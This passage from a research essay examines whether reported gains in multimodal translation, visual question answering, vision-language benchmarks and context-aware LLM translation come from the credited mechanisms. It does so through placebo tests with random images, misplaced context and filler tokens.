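Even so, papers continued to report gains on complete captions. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, reproduced gains of this kind with a model built to reveal how much of the picture it used. Their Gated Fusion model computes

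H = H_text + Λ · (picture vector)

where H_text is the encoded caption and Λ is a set of learned gate values between 0 and 1.

Before adding images, the researchers looked for a good size for the text-only model. The standard size, 49 million parameters, was far too large for the 29,000 training captions.

| English–German captions, 2016 test set (Wu and colleagues) | Parameters, millions | BLEU |
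|---|---|---|
| Text-only, standard size | 49.1 | 38.33 |
| Text-only, small | 36.5 | 39.68 |
| Text-only, tiny | 2.6 | 41.02 |
| Gated Fusion, tiny, with random vectors | 2.9 | 41.53 |
| Gated Fusion, tiny, with pictures | 2.9 | 41.96 |

Shrinking the text-only model raised its score by 2.7 BLEU, and adding pictures raised it by another 0.9. Comparing the tiny model with pictures to a text-only model of standard size would therefore have shown a gain of 3.6 BLEU, three quarters of it from the smaller size. The tiny text-only model also beat two recently published models that used pictures, which had scored 39.7 and 39.8.

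The remaining 0.9 can't have come from using the pictures during translation. After training, the average gate value on this test set was 4.5 × 10⁻²¹, and no individual value on any test set exceeded 10⁻¹⁰. Computers usually store the numbers in these vectors to about seven significant digits, so adding a picture vector of ordinary size multiplied by 10⁻²¹ leaves the text vector unchanged. Vijayan, Bowen and colleagues (2024), in *The case for evaluating multimodal translation models on text datasets*, later confirmed this by giving the trained model random photographs, which produced the same BLEU scores on two test sets as the correct photographs.

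The gate started above 0.5, was still at about 0.48 after the first pass through the training data, and then fell gradually to almost zero. Wu and colleagues therefore suspected that the pictures had acted as regularisation early in training. To test this, they replaced the picture features with random numbers in Gated Fusion and two older designs, and compared both versions of each design with the text-only model on three test sets in two languages. Models with real pictures beat the text-only model in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and models with random numbers did so in 13. The average gain was 0.26 BLEU with pictures and 0.24 with random numbers.

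The weights also shrank, as the theory of training with noise predicts. Compared with the text-only model, the length of the vector of all weights was 2.3% smaller after training with pictures and 4.8% smaller after training with random numbers. The researchers then tried weight decay, a regularisation method that pulls every weight towards zero. A text-only model with a well-chosen amount of weight decay did at least as well as the models with pictures.

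Their oddest result concerns 160,000 sentence pairs from a collection without pictures. A second model, RMMT, searches for pictures that suit a sentence, and here it had to choose five for each sentence from the Multi30K photographs. This raised BLEU from 28.62 to 29.03, but weight decay without pictures raised it to 29.14.

Wu and colleagues state that the gains "are in fact results of the regularization effect". The evidence against the credited mechanism is stronger than the evidence for regularization. The average gain of a quarter of a BLEU point is small enough to come from random seeds or the 0.3 million extra parameters. In *Tackling Ambiguity with Images*, Futeral, Schmid and colleagues (2022) retrained Gated Fusion and a similarly small text-only model three times each, and the gain disappeared. On the same German test set, Gated Fusion scored 38.7 BLEU and the text-only model scored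 38.5. In French, the text-only model led 59.4 to 58.7.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with missing words. They hid about 45% of the text by removing every word that occurs more than 30 times in Multi30K, except function words. The text-only model's score dropped to 11.39 BLEU. Gated Fusion reached 14.79 with real pictures but only 11.40 with random numbers, and RMMT reached 16.67 with real pictures and 12.08 with random numbers. Weight decay added less than 0.3 BLEU. Regularisation can't replace missing information, so this time the real pictures had a large advantage.

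The RMMT score is harder to interpret because that model uses the sentence to search for its pictures. If the search had access to the hidden words, the pictures could have carried information about them. Even this best score recovered less than a fifth of the drop in score caused by hiding the words.

In this experiment, Gated Fusion's gate averaged 0.047 with real pictures and 0.032 with random numbers, so a partly open gate did not show that the input was useful.

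### Captions that can't be translated without the picture

Multi30K is a poor test of whether pictures help translation. Futeral and colleagues searched its English–French test sets for captions containing an ambiguous noun or verb whose meaning the picture made clear. They found 21 in one set of 1,000 captions, 20 in another set of 1,000 and 6 in a third set of 461, even though the captions in the third set were chosen for their ambiguous verbs. Resolving these ambiguities could therefore improve at most about 2% of the translations, even for a model that understood pictures perfectly, and a text-only model would already get some of those right by guessing.

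Other researchers had built test sets of ambiguous words, but *Towards Zero-Shot Multimodal Machine Translation* (2024) points out that text-only systems can do very well on them. One meaning is often much more common than the other, or the rest of the sentence shows which meaning is intended.

Futeral and colleagues avoided this problem with CoMMuTE, a contrastive test that has the same balanced design as Bawden and colleagues' pronoun test and includes 29 of their examples. Each of its 155 English sentences has two translations and two pictures. For "We'll have to get rid of that mole", one picture shows a mark on someone's skin (*grain de beauté* in French) and the other shows the animal (*taupe*). For each picture, the model has to assign the matching translation a higher probability than the other one, and a text-only model scores exactly 50%.

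The researchers also built a model, VGAMT, by adding image input to a strong text-only translation model trained on millions of sentence pairs. They trained VGAMT by alternating between two tasks, translating captions and filling in hidden words in other captions using the picture.

| English–French (Futeral and colleagues) | BLEU, 2016 captions | CoMMuTE accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Strong text-only model | 67.2 | 50.0 |
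| Gated Fusion | 58.7 | 50.0 |
| VGAMT without the hidden-word training | 67.7 | 52.0 |
| VGAMT | 67.2 | 67.1 |

CoMMuTE shows a difference between VGAMT and the text-only model that BLEU doesn't. VGAMT scored 67.1% on CoMMuTE, so when the picture changed, it must have switched translations correctly for about 53 more sentences than it switched wrongly. The effect was smaller in German (59.0%) and Czech (55.6%), so the model missed most of the ambiguities in those languages.

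The hidden-word training made most of the difference, probably because it trained the model to use the pictures. But it also added about two million captioned pictures, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

Gated Fusion and two other earlier designs scored between 49% and 51% on CoMMuTE in French and German. Vijayan and colleagues also obtained 50% for Gated Fusion on an earlier version of CoMMuTE with 50 sentences. When they tested the model on news articles, it scored about 1 BLEU, compared with 36 to 41 for a text-only system trained for news. Part of that gap comes from vocabulary, since more than half of the distinct words in one of the news sets never occur in the Multi30K training captions. Still, a gain of 0.9 BLEU on captions has little practical value if the model translates news this poorly.

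### Training a model to look in the right place

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question about it, such as "Is this food sweet?" Here the picture is part of the basic task, and researchers add guidance during training about which regions of it matter, based on people's judgements. They credit the score gains to visual grounding, which means basing the answer on the relevant part of the picture.

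Two methods of this kind, HINT and SCR, penalise the model during training if regions that people consider unimportant influence its answer more than important ones do. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested both methods with deliberately irrelevant or random guidance. In one version they reversed the human judgements, which trained the model to rely on irrelevant regions. In another they chose the important regions at random, and in a third they chose new random regions on every pass through the data.

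| Accuracy in %, average of five runs (Shrestha and colleagues) | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The guidance raised scores by 8 or 9 points whether it was right, wrong or meaningless. Models given different versions also tended to get the same questions right and wrong. A model with relevant guidance and one with placebo guidance were both right or both wrong about 90% of the time.

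The explanation lies in the test set, VQA-CP, whose makers deliberately gave the training and test questions different answer frequencies to expose models that rely on which answers were common in training. For yes/no questions, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" is more common in the test. Suppose "no" is right for 70% of the training questions but only 30% of the test questions. A model that always answers "no" then scores 30% on the test. If it loses this bias and guesses "yes" and "no" equally often, it scores 50%, a gain of 20 points without learning anything about pictures.

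The results for different kinds of question fit this account. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 41% to between 65% and 75%, and the highest figures came from random regions. Accuracy on questions answered with a number, many of which require the model to find and count objects, stayed between 11% and 14%. A model that lost its preference for "no" but had no other information to use would reach only 50% on yes/no questions. To reach 75%, the model must also have used evidence that this preference had outweighed, or have started to favour "yes".

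Shrestha and colleagues then tried to produce the gain without guidance. They added a penalty that pushes the model's score for every possible answer, including the right one, towards zero. Applying it to only 1% of the training questions raised test accuracy to 48.9%. Like HINT and SCR, it also lowered accuracy on the training questions, from 84% to 78%. In a related data set, answer frequencies don't change between training and test, so the model's habits are useful. Weakening them there, with the penalty or either guidance method, lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

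Relevant guidance slightly strengthened the credited mechanism, but placebo guidance raised accuracy just as much. The region that most influenced the answer was among the three most relevant ones for 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR, both higher than with placebo guidance. Yin and colleagues' translation model improved after they trained its attention on words that translators had highlighted, but it would need the same placebo test before anyone could credit the gain to the highlighted words.

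Changing the answer frequencies also doesn't ensure that a model has to look at the right region. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, examined two models on several tests of this kind. On the two tests built from the GQA data set, between 64% and 68% of the correct answers were badly grounded by their measure. They conclude that accuracy and grounding can each improve on such tests without the other improving.

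### Do current models need the picture?

Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, now answer questions about charts, documents and photographs. The simplest way to check whether a benchmark needs the picture is to remove it. If the score stays high, the picture isn't needed, because the model can get the answers from the wording, general knowledge or a default answer that happens to be right. A high score without the picture doesn't show that the model ignores pictures when it has them. The translation model VGAMT matched a text-only model on Multi30K but still used pictures on CoMMuTE, whereas Gated Fusion failed to use them even on CoMMuTE, where it needed them.

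On some 3D puzzles, removing the pictures barely changes a model's score. A default answer can be effective without them. If the right answer to a counting question is "three" in 43% of cases, a model that always answers "three" scores 43% without seeing any pictures.

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models with and without 540 pictures from 21 existing benchmarks. On the original questions, the models scored 40% to 69% with the picture and 5% to 9% without it. The researchers also had another AI model write new, harder questions from the picture alone, so that the wording would reveal as little as possible. On these, the models scored 10% to 42% with the picture and 2% to 4% without it.

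Both sets of questions therefore need the picture, and the models use it. The low scores without pictures partly reflect the format, since a model is much less likely to guess an open answer correctly than a yes or no. The researchers did not run this test on the larger commercial models in their study.

Singla and colleagues attribute the lower scores on the new questions to models' reliance on wording and memorised knowledge. Their test gives only limited support for this, because it shows that the wording rarely produces a right answer but doesn't show that it produced the wrong ones. The models may have used the picture but misread it, or made errors in reasoning. An AI rater also scored the new questions as harder (4.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.5), and human reviewers had to correct 43% of the answers supplied with them.

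The paper's proposed remedy has the same problem. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model, rewarding answers that were correct and properly formatted. Its accuracy on 100 held-out questions of the hardest type rose from 21.5% to 39.3%, and it also improved on questions from new sources. They credit these gains to the model relying less on text. But the reward doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer, and their test without pictures covered only models that hadn't had this training. Training a control model the same way with mismatched pictures would show how much of the gain depends on seeing the right ones.

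A model may need only a fraction of a picture to do well on a benchmark. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, studied POPE, a widely used test of hallucination (claiming to see things that aren't there). POPE asks yes/no questions about whether a particular object is in a photograph. A vision-language model receives the photograph as a series of image tokens, vectors that each start out representing one small patch. When the researchers deleted a random 75% of these tokens, accuracy fell by only about 3 points in two of the models they tested.

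The surviving tokens may still describe the deleted ones, because the image encoder mixes information between patches before the deletion. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the result even if the models do rely on the image. When the researchers instead blacked out 75% of the photograph, accuracy in seven models fell from between 94% and 98% to between 76% and 81%. With no photograph, it fell to between 50% and 57%, about what guessing would achieve. Models therefore do need the photograph to do well on POPE, though often a quarter of it is enough.

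On another benchmark, A-OKVQA, the seven models still scored 38% to 51% without the picture. Its multiple-choice questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The models' higher scores suggest that many of these questions don't need the picture.

Experiments that changed only the object are more revealing. Lan and colleagues took POPE photographs that contained the object and blacked out its exact shape. The models still said it was there in 67% to 94% of cases. They may have recognised the outline, but when a black rectangle covered that too, they still answered "yes" in 44% to 84% of cases. The researchers also used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated, so that the right answer became "no". Six models still answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time.

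Those answers probably come from the rest of the scene. A model that sees a baseball player in position may report a glove because players usually wear one. It would then be using the picture, but not the part that the question is about. The wording of the question doesn't explain the answers, because without a photograph the models had little preference for "yes" or "no".

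## Do large language models gain from added text for the reasons given?

A large language model translates a sentence or answers a question by continuing a text called the prompt. Users can give it context by pasting the earlier sentences into that prompt. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so regularisation, the leading rival explanation for the gains of older translation models, can't explain a gain from the pasted text. Placebo tests are also much easier to run, because researchers can swap the text without retraining the model.

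Added text could still raise scores through other side effects. It may indicate the language, length and layout the user expects, or the topic and style. It gives the model more positions at which to compute before answering. It may also make the prompt more like the model's training texts, which tends to make the output more reliable. Irrelevant text could have most of these effects too. If developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of one task, its parameters do change, so regularisation and extra training are again possible causes.

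### Earlier sentences in the prompt

Early placebo tests gave mixed results. In a 2023 experiment described in the survey *Beyond the Sentence* (Appicharla, Gain and colleagues, 2025), Bawden and Yvon put one translated example before each line of dialogue. The open model Bloom did only very slightly better when the example was the previous line than when it was a random one. Sia and Duh, also in 2023, used five translated sentences and found a clearer advantage for the five just before the one being translated. Random sentences from the same document worked better than random sentences from elsewhere, which suggests that part of the benefit came from a shared topic or vocabulary.

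Mohammed and Niculae gave nine language models from 2023 and 2024 the same placebos they gave their small joined-sentence model. Each prompt contained up to five earlier sentences of a talk, with their human translations.

| BLEU, English–German talks (Mohammed and Niculae) | No context | Random tokens | Sentences from another talk | Real earlier sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20.8 | 1.5 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
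| Llama-2 13B | 2.1 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 25.5 |
| TowerInstruct 13B | 28.4 | 27.2 | 28.0 | 29.1 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 28.6 | 27.9 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

Context from the right talk raised Llama-2 13B's score by 23.4 points, and sentences from the wrong talk raised it by 21.1. The wrong sentences contained no information about the talk being translated, but they showed the model the layout, an English line followed by a German one. The model needed to see this because its developers had not trained it to follow instructions. COMET rose much less, from 76.0 without context to 81.6 with the wrong talk and 82.8 with the right one, so the model was probably translating fairly well without context but surrounding its translations with other text.

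TowerInstruct and EuroLLM had already learned to follow translation instructions, and context from the wrong talk hardly changed their scores. EuroLLM's gain of 2.2 BLEU came almost entirely from relevant context. This is better evidence that a model uses its context than we have for most of the older multi-encoder models.

This result doesn't show which information the model used. The context included human translations of the same talk, so the model could copy the translator's preferred terms and form of address, and BLEU scores are higher when the wording matches that translator's. COMET, which depends less on exact wording, was only 0.6 points higher with the right talk than with the wrong one. A user translating a new document has no human translation to paste in. The survey reports that in one experiment, fine-tuned models given their own earlier translations instead did worse, because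 errors carried over from sentence to sentence.

### Do the models use the antecedent?

Mohammed and Niculae also gave the language models their ContraPro test with replaced antecedents, using items whose antecedent was one to five sentences earlier. The table shows how often each model wrote the expected pronoun in its own translation.

| Expected German pronoun written, % (Mohammed and Niculae) | No context | Random tokens | Real context, antecedent replaced | Real context |
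|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small joined-sentence translation model | 41.7 | 32.6 | 53.5 | 56.2 |
| ALMA 13B | 24.6 | 5.7 | 29.7 | 35.5 |
| TowerInstruct 7B | 29.9 | 14.5 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 29.7 | 24.5 | 21.8 | 29.6 |

ALMA, a language model fine-tuned for translation, is the clearest case. It gained 11 points from context and lost 6 of them when the antecedent changed, so about half of its gain depended on that noun. EuroLLM also reacted to the noun, losing 8 points from the same edit, but it did no better with the real context than with none. Its general quality on these subtitles fell sharply when it received context (COMET dropped from 61.5 to 43.7), which may have hidden a benefit for pronouns. The paper doesn't explain this drop, which did not happen on the talks.

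The small translation model beat all nine language models on this test, though it scored far below EuroLLM and TowerInstruct on the talks. Mohammed and Niculae conclude that the language models' better general translation does not extend to pronouns.

When the models instead chose between ready-made translations, random tokens worked surprisingly well as context. TowerInstruct 7B chose the right German pronoun in 49.8% of cases without context, 51.9% with real context and 58.0% with random tokens. The random tokens may have weakened the model's default preference for one pronoun, which helps on this balanced test. When the model wrote its own translations, the same tokens halved the share of correct pronouns, so the higher contrastive score did not indicate better translation.

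Later models do much better, at least when the prompt tells them what to look for. Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, gave twelve models the French pronoun test by Bawden and colleagues, on which a model that ignores the context can't beat 50%. They asked each model to choose between two translations, and one version of the prompt listed steps to follow, such as finding what the pronoun refers to. On the half of the test set used for final testing, GPT-4o chose correctly 97% of the time with those steps and 90% with the simplest prompt. Bawden and colleagues' best model had reached 72.5% on the full set. Llama 3.2, with about 3 billion parameters, stayed at 50% and nearly always picked the option in the same position.

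GPT-4o must have used something in the French context, unless it had memorized the items, which have been public for years. The seven-point difference between its two prompts is weaker evidence, because the test half has only 100 items, each shown twice with the options in a different order, so the difference corresponds to about seven items. GPT-4's score changed in the opposite direction, falling from 94% to 88% with the listed steps.

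### A pronoun gain that survives a better baseline

In the older translation models, the gain from context often vanished once the baseline improved. *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding* (Mohammed, Niculae and Zerva, 2025) provides a similar comparison for language models, although the experiment was designed for another purpose. The models normally write the most probable next token at each step. In quality-aware decoding, the model instead produces 50 translations, and a program keeps the one that most resembles the others. Pronoun translation is scored by F1 on talks in six language pairs.

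| TowerInstruct 13B (Mohammed and colleagues) | BLEU | COMET | Pronoun F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context, most probable tokens | 21.0 | 81.5 | 51.3 |
| No context, best of 50 translations | 31.1 | 85.7 | 60.3 |
| Five earlier sentence pairs, most probable tokens | 21.0 | 79.6 | 62.0 |
| Five earlier sentence pairs, best of 50 translations | 33.0 | 86.1 | 71.0 |

Choosing among 50 translations raised the pronoun score by 9 points without any context, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model used the earlier sentences. But context added 10.7 points both with and without this selection. If the two methods had been correcting the same errors, context should have added less with selection. The result doesn't hold for every model, since Gemma 3's gain from context fell from 3.6 points to 1.3 with selection.

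With the ordinary way of writing, context left TowerInstruct's BLEU score unchanged and lowered its COMET score by almost two points, while its pronouns improved. There is still no placebo test using sentences from the wrong talk, so we can't tell how much of the 10.7 points came from relevant information.

### Fine-tuning brings back the old confounds

Dou, Tian and colleagues (2025) did test a model with the wrong context in *Speech Translation Refinement using Large Language Models*. Their language model takes an automatic English transcript and a draft German translation from a speech translation system, and corrects both. They fine-tuned one version on single sentences and another on groups of three consecutive sentences. They then tested the second version on groups that they had shuffled within each talk or across talks.

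| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, English–German (Dou and colleagues) | BLEU | COMET | Pronoun accuracy, % | Transcript word errors, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence at a time | 32.04 | 82.0 | – | 9.27 |
| Three consecutive sentences | 32.43 | 82.4 | 68.6 | 8.95 |
| Three sentences, shuffled within the talk | 31.70 | 81.6 | 68.2 | 9.43 |
| Three sentences, shuffled across talks | 31.26 | 81.5 | 67.8 | 9.69 |

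Shuffling context across talks lowered the score by 1.17 BLEU, and the paper concludes that the model makes effective use of document context. The scores support a weaker claim, because the model with real context was only 0.39 BLEU ahead of the version without context. The other 0.78 of the drop was harm from shuffled context, a kind of input absent from fine-tuning. Pronoun accuracy fell by less than one point, so pronouns can't explain much of the drop.

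Shuffling within talks keeps the topic and breaks only the links between neighbouring sentences, and it accounted for 0.73 of the 1.17 points lost. So topic alone seems to matter less for this model than having the right neighbouring sentences. That would fit the task, since a misheard word can often be recovered from the sentence before it.

The 0.39 BLEU difference is between two separately fine-tuned models, which may differ for reasons other than context. *Balancing Global Quality and Pronoun-Specific Feedback for Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2025) warns against taking the comparison as "a controlled estimate of the effect of preceding context alone", because its context-aware model had an additional round of fine-tuning that its model without context did not.

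Larger gains from document fine-tuning are even harder to credit to context. In *DocHPLT*, O'Brien, Malik and colleagues (2025) collected 124 million pairs of translated web documents and used a small part of them to fine-tune two language models for five languages. The training examples were single sentences, chunks of two, five or ten sentences, or whole documents, with the same total amount of text. At test time, every model translated a whole document in one pass. Models fine-tuned on ten-sentence chunks beat those fine-tuned on whole documents in all 20 BLEU comparisons, so more context in training was not always better. The table shows one of the largest differences. WMT24++ is a separate test set with shorter documents.

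| Llama 3.1 8B, English–Icelandic, BLEU (O'Brien and colleagues) | Web documents | WMT24++ |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| Fine-tuned on single sentences | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Fine-tuned on ten-sentence chunks | 32.1 | 8.9 |
| Fine-tuned on whole documents | 26.4 | 6.6 |

On the web documents, fine-tuning on ten-sentence chunks scored 25.6 BLEU higher than fine-tuning on single sentences. Much of that difference probably reflects familiarity with the input format rather than the use of links between sentences. Fine-tuning on single sentences left the model far worse than no fine-tuning at all, even though both models received the same complete documents at test time, probably because the model had learned to translate one sentence and then had trouble with a long input.

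The WMT24++ results fit this reading. The same change raised Llama's score by only 2.8 BLEU, and the other model, Qwen2.5 7B, did better with single sentences than with ten-sentence chunks in Icelandic, Malayalam and Urdu. O'Brien and colleagues say that fine-tuned models may have gained from more exposure to a language or to document-length input and output.

A similar experiment shows the format effect in the length of the output. In *Multilingual Contextualization of Large Language Models for Document-Level Machine Translation*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on documents, chunks and sentences. Fine-tuning raised TowerInstruct-Mistral 7B's document-level BLEU score for translating talks into English from 2.4 to 26.8. Before fine-tuning, the model left out most of each talk, and BLEU's penalty for short output multiplied its score by 0.21. Under the usual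 formula, the penalty is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output, so a penalty of 0.21 means that the output was only about 39% as long as the reference. The published penalty is an average over six languages, so this is approximate.

Qwen2.5 7B could already handle whole talks, and it gained 6 points in the same direction, from 34.6 to 40.6. On Chinese web novels, its document-level BLEU rose by 15 points, but document-level COMET rose by only 0.2 and sentence-level COMET fell by 7. The fine-tuning data included novels from the same collection, so the model may have picked up the translators' wording more than it learned to connect sentences. Ramos and colleagues' main comparisons don't include models fine-tuned on documents made of unrelated sentences, which would have separated the effect of the format from the effect of the context.

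### When more context doesn't help

Long context can also lower scores. *Loong* (2026) reports that, with Qwen3 8B, two document-level methods scored 86.7 and 86.4 on sentence-level COMET, below the 86.9 of plain sentence-by-sentence translation. A system that chose which earlier material to include scored 87.3.

*Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested four models on correcting English–Korean machine translations, with and without the entire document in the prompt. Three professional translators ranked GPT-4o-mini's corrections for 886 segments. The average rank improved from 2.39 to 2.22 with the document, just below the 0.19 difference needed for statistical significance. Every BLEU score fell. The two GPT models lost about 1.5 to 2 points against the human translation, Qwen2.5 32B lost 10 and Llama 3 8B lost 13. The Llama model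 is a poor test, since it has a short context window and its developers don't list Korean among its languages.

Human rankings improved slightly while automatic scores fell, so it is unclear what the scores can detect. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) built documents that no context-aware system would produce. They took each sentence or paragraph of a Korean translation from a different system, so names, style and forms of politeness could change from one to the next. Ten professional translators scored individual segments while looking at the whole document, as is now standard practice. The same segments averaged 86.9 out of 100 in the mixed documents and 86.1 in coherent ones. All 14 automatic metrics, including some made for whole documents, also gave the two kinds of document equivalent scores.

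Readers could see the inconsistency. When three raters saw both versions of a passage and had to pick the one by a single translator, they chose the coherent version in 87.3% of trials. But the scoring method gave the translators no way to record it. A rise in a language model's document-level score therefore probably comes from better individual sentences, and the score may not change if context makes a translation more consistent. The experiment covers one language pair, and Korean has no grammatical gender, so it can't show whether translators would have penalised a German pronoun of the wrong gender.

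### Meaningless tokens in place of reasoning

A model can also add text to its own input by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Ataee and colleagues tested this on both translation and multiple choice. On the French pronoun sentences, reasoning raised GPT-4o's BLEU score from 49 to 54 and Phi-4's from 43 to 49, but lowered Llama 3.2's from 27 to 23. Models that were already good gained most. The credited mechanism is that the written steps identify the pronoun's antecedent. But writing a few hundred tokens before answering also means the model does more computation, regardless of their content.

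The placebo for added text is filler, a fixed string of tokens unrelated to the question. A language model processes every token through all its layers, and each position can use results from earlier positions. A hundred filler tokens after a question therefore give the model a hundred more positions for computation without adding any information.

For several years, filler tokens seemed not to help ordinary models. Pfau and colleagues found in 2024 that fillers improved performance only when researchers had trained the model to use them. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes an earlier test in which commercial models gained nothing when dots replaced their reasoning. By late 2025 that had changed. Greenblatt reported that 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18% to 34% on questions that require linking three facts.

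*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on nested arithmetic and four-digit multiplication. After ten solved examples, the models had to answer immediately, with or without the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer.

| Accuracy, % (Baherwani and colleagues) | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
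|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, but the researchers caution that selection effects may have distorted this result, and the model's provider doesn't allow them to insert text into its answer. GPT-5.5 scored above 98% on both tasks without filler, so problems of this difficulty can no longer be used to measure the effect in the strongest models.

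The gains come from text without relevant content, but that alone doesn't show that the model used the extra positions to compute. To test this explanation, the researchers gave Qwen3 235B multiplication problems without solved examples and blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text. Those positions could no longer process the question, yet the improvement remained. In that setting it must have had another cause, perhaps a change in how the model spread its attention or in the position of the answer.

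Evidence from a different task, counting the variables in code, fits the credited mechanism better. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the correct answer from the vectors at the filler positions. From the fifteenth layer on, the classifier did better when the filler was animal names, which helped the model a lot, than when it was Fibonacci numbers, which helped only a little. So information about the answer was present where extra computation would leave it, though the model may not have used it.

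Which filler worked also depended on the rest of the prompt. On multiplication, several of the strings that hurt Qwen3 235B most when the prompt had no solved examples helped it most when the prompt had ten. If extra positions were all that mattered, any string of the same length should have worked about equally well. Some fillers changed the form of the answer. Lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced Qwen3.5 397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero because the model gave long answers instead of short ones.

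### What changes with stronger models

Stronger models tend to be less sensitive to irrelevant context. The survey by Appicharla and colleagues cites a 2024 prompting study in which models with 14 to 72 billion parameters handled random examples better than smaller ones did. Kim and Kim found that corrupted documents affected the GPT models much less than the open models.

That robustness has two possible explanations. A model may filter out irrelevant text, or it may make little use of any context. Kim and Kim favour the second explanation for post-editing, because the real document brought no significant benefit either. GPT-4o's result on the French pronouns shows that a model of the same family can use context when the prompt directs it to the relevant part and the answer depends on it. In ordinary documents, few corrections depend on another sentence, so this ability could easily leave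 a ranking of 886 segments unchanged.

The effect of filler has changed in the opposite direction. Filler did nothing for the commercial models in the early test, but it added 10 points or more for some of the models in 2026. Size alone doesn't predict the gain, since Qwen3 235B gained nothing from the counting filler. These gains complicate placebo tests on recent models, because meaningless text can now raise a score by itself. Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly with a bare prompt, 58% with an irrelevant passage and 60% with a relevant one of the same length. A comparison with the bare prompt would credit the relevant passage with 10 points, although its content accounts for only 2.
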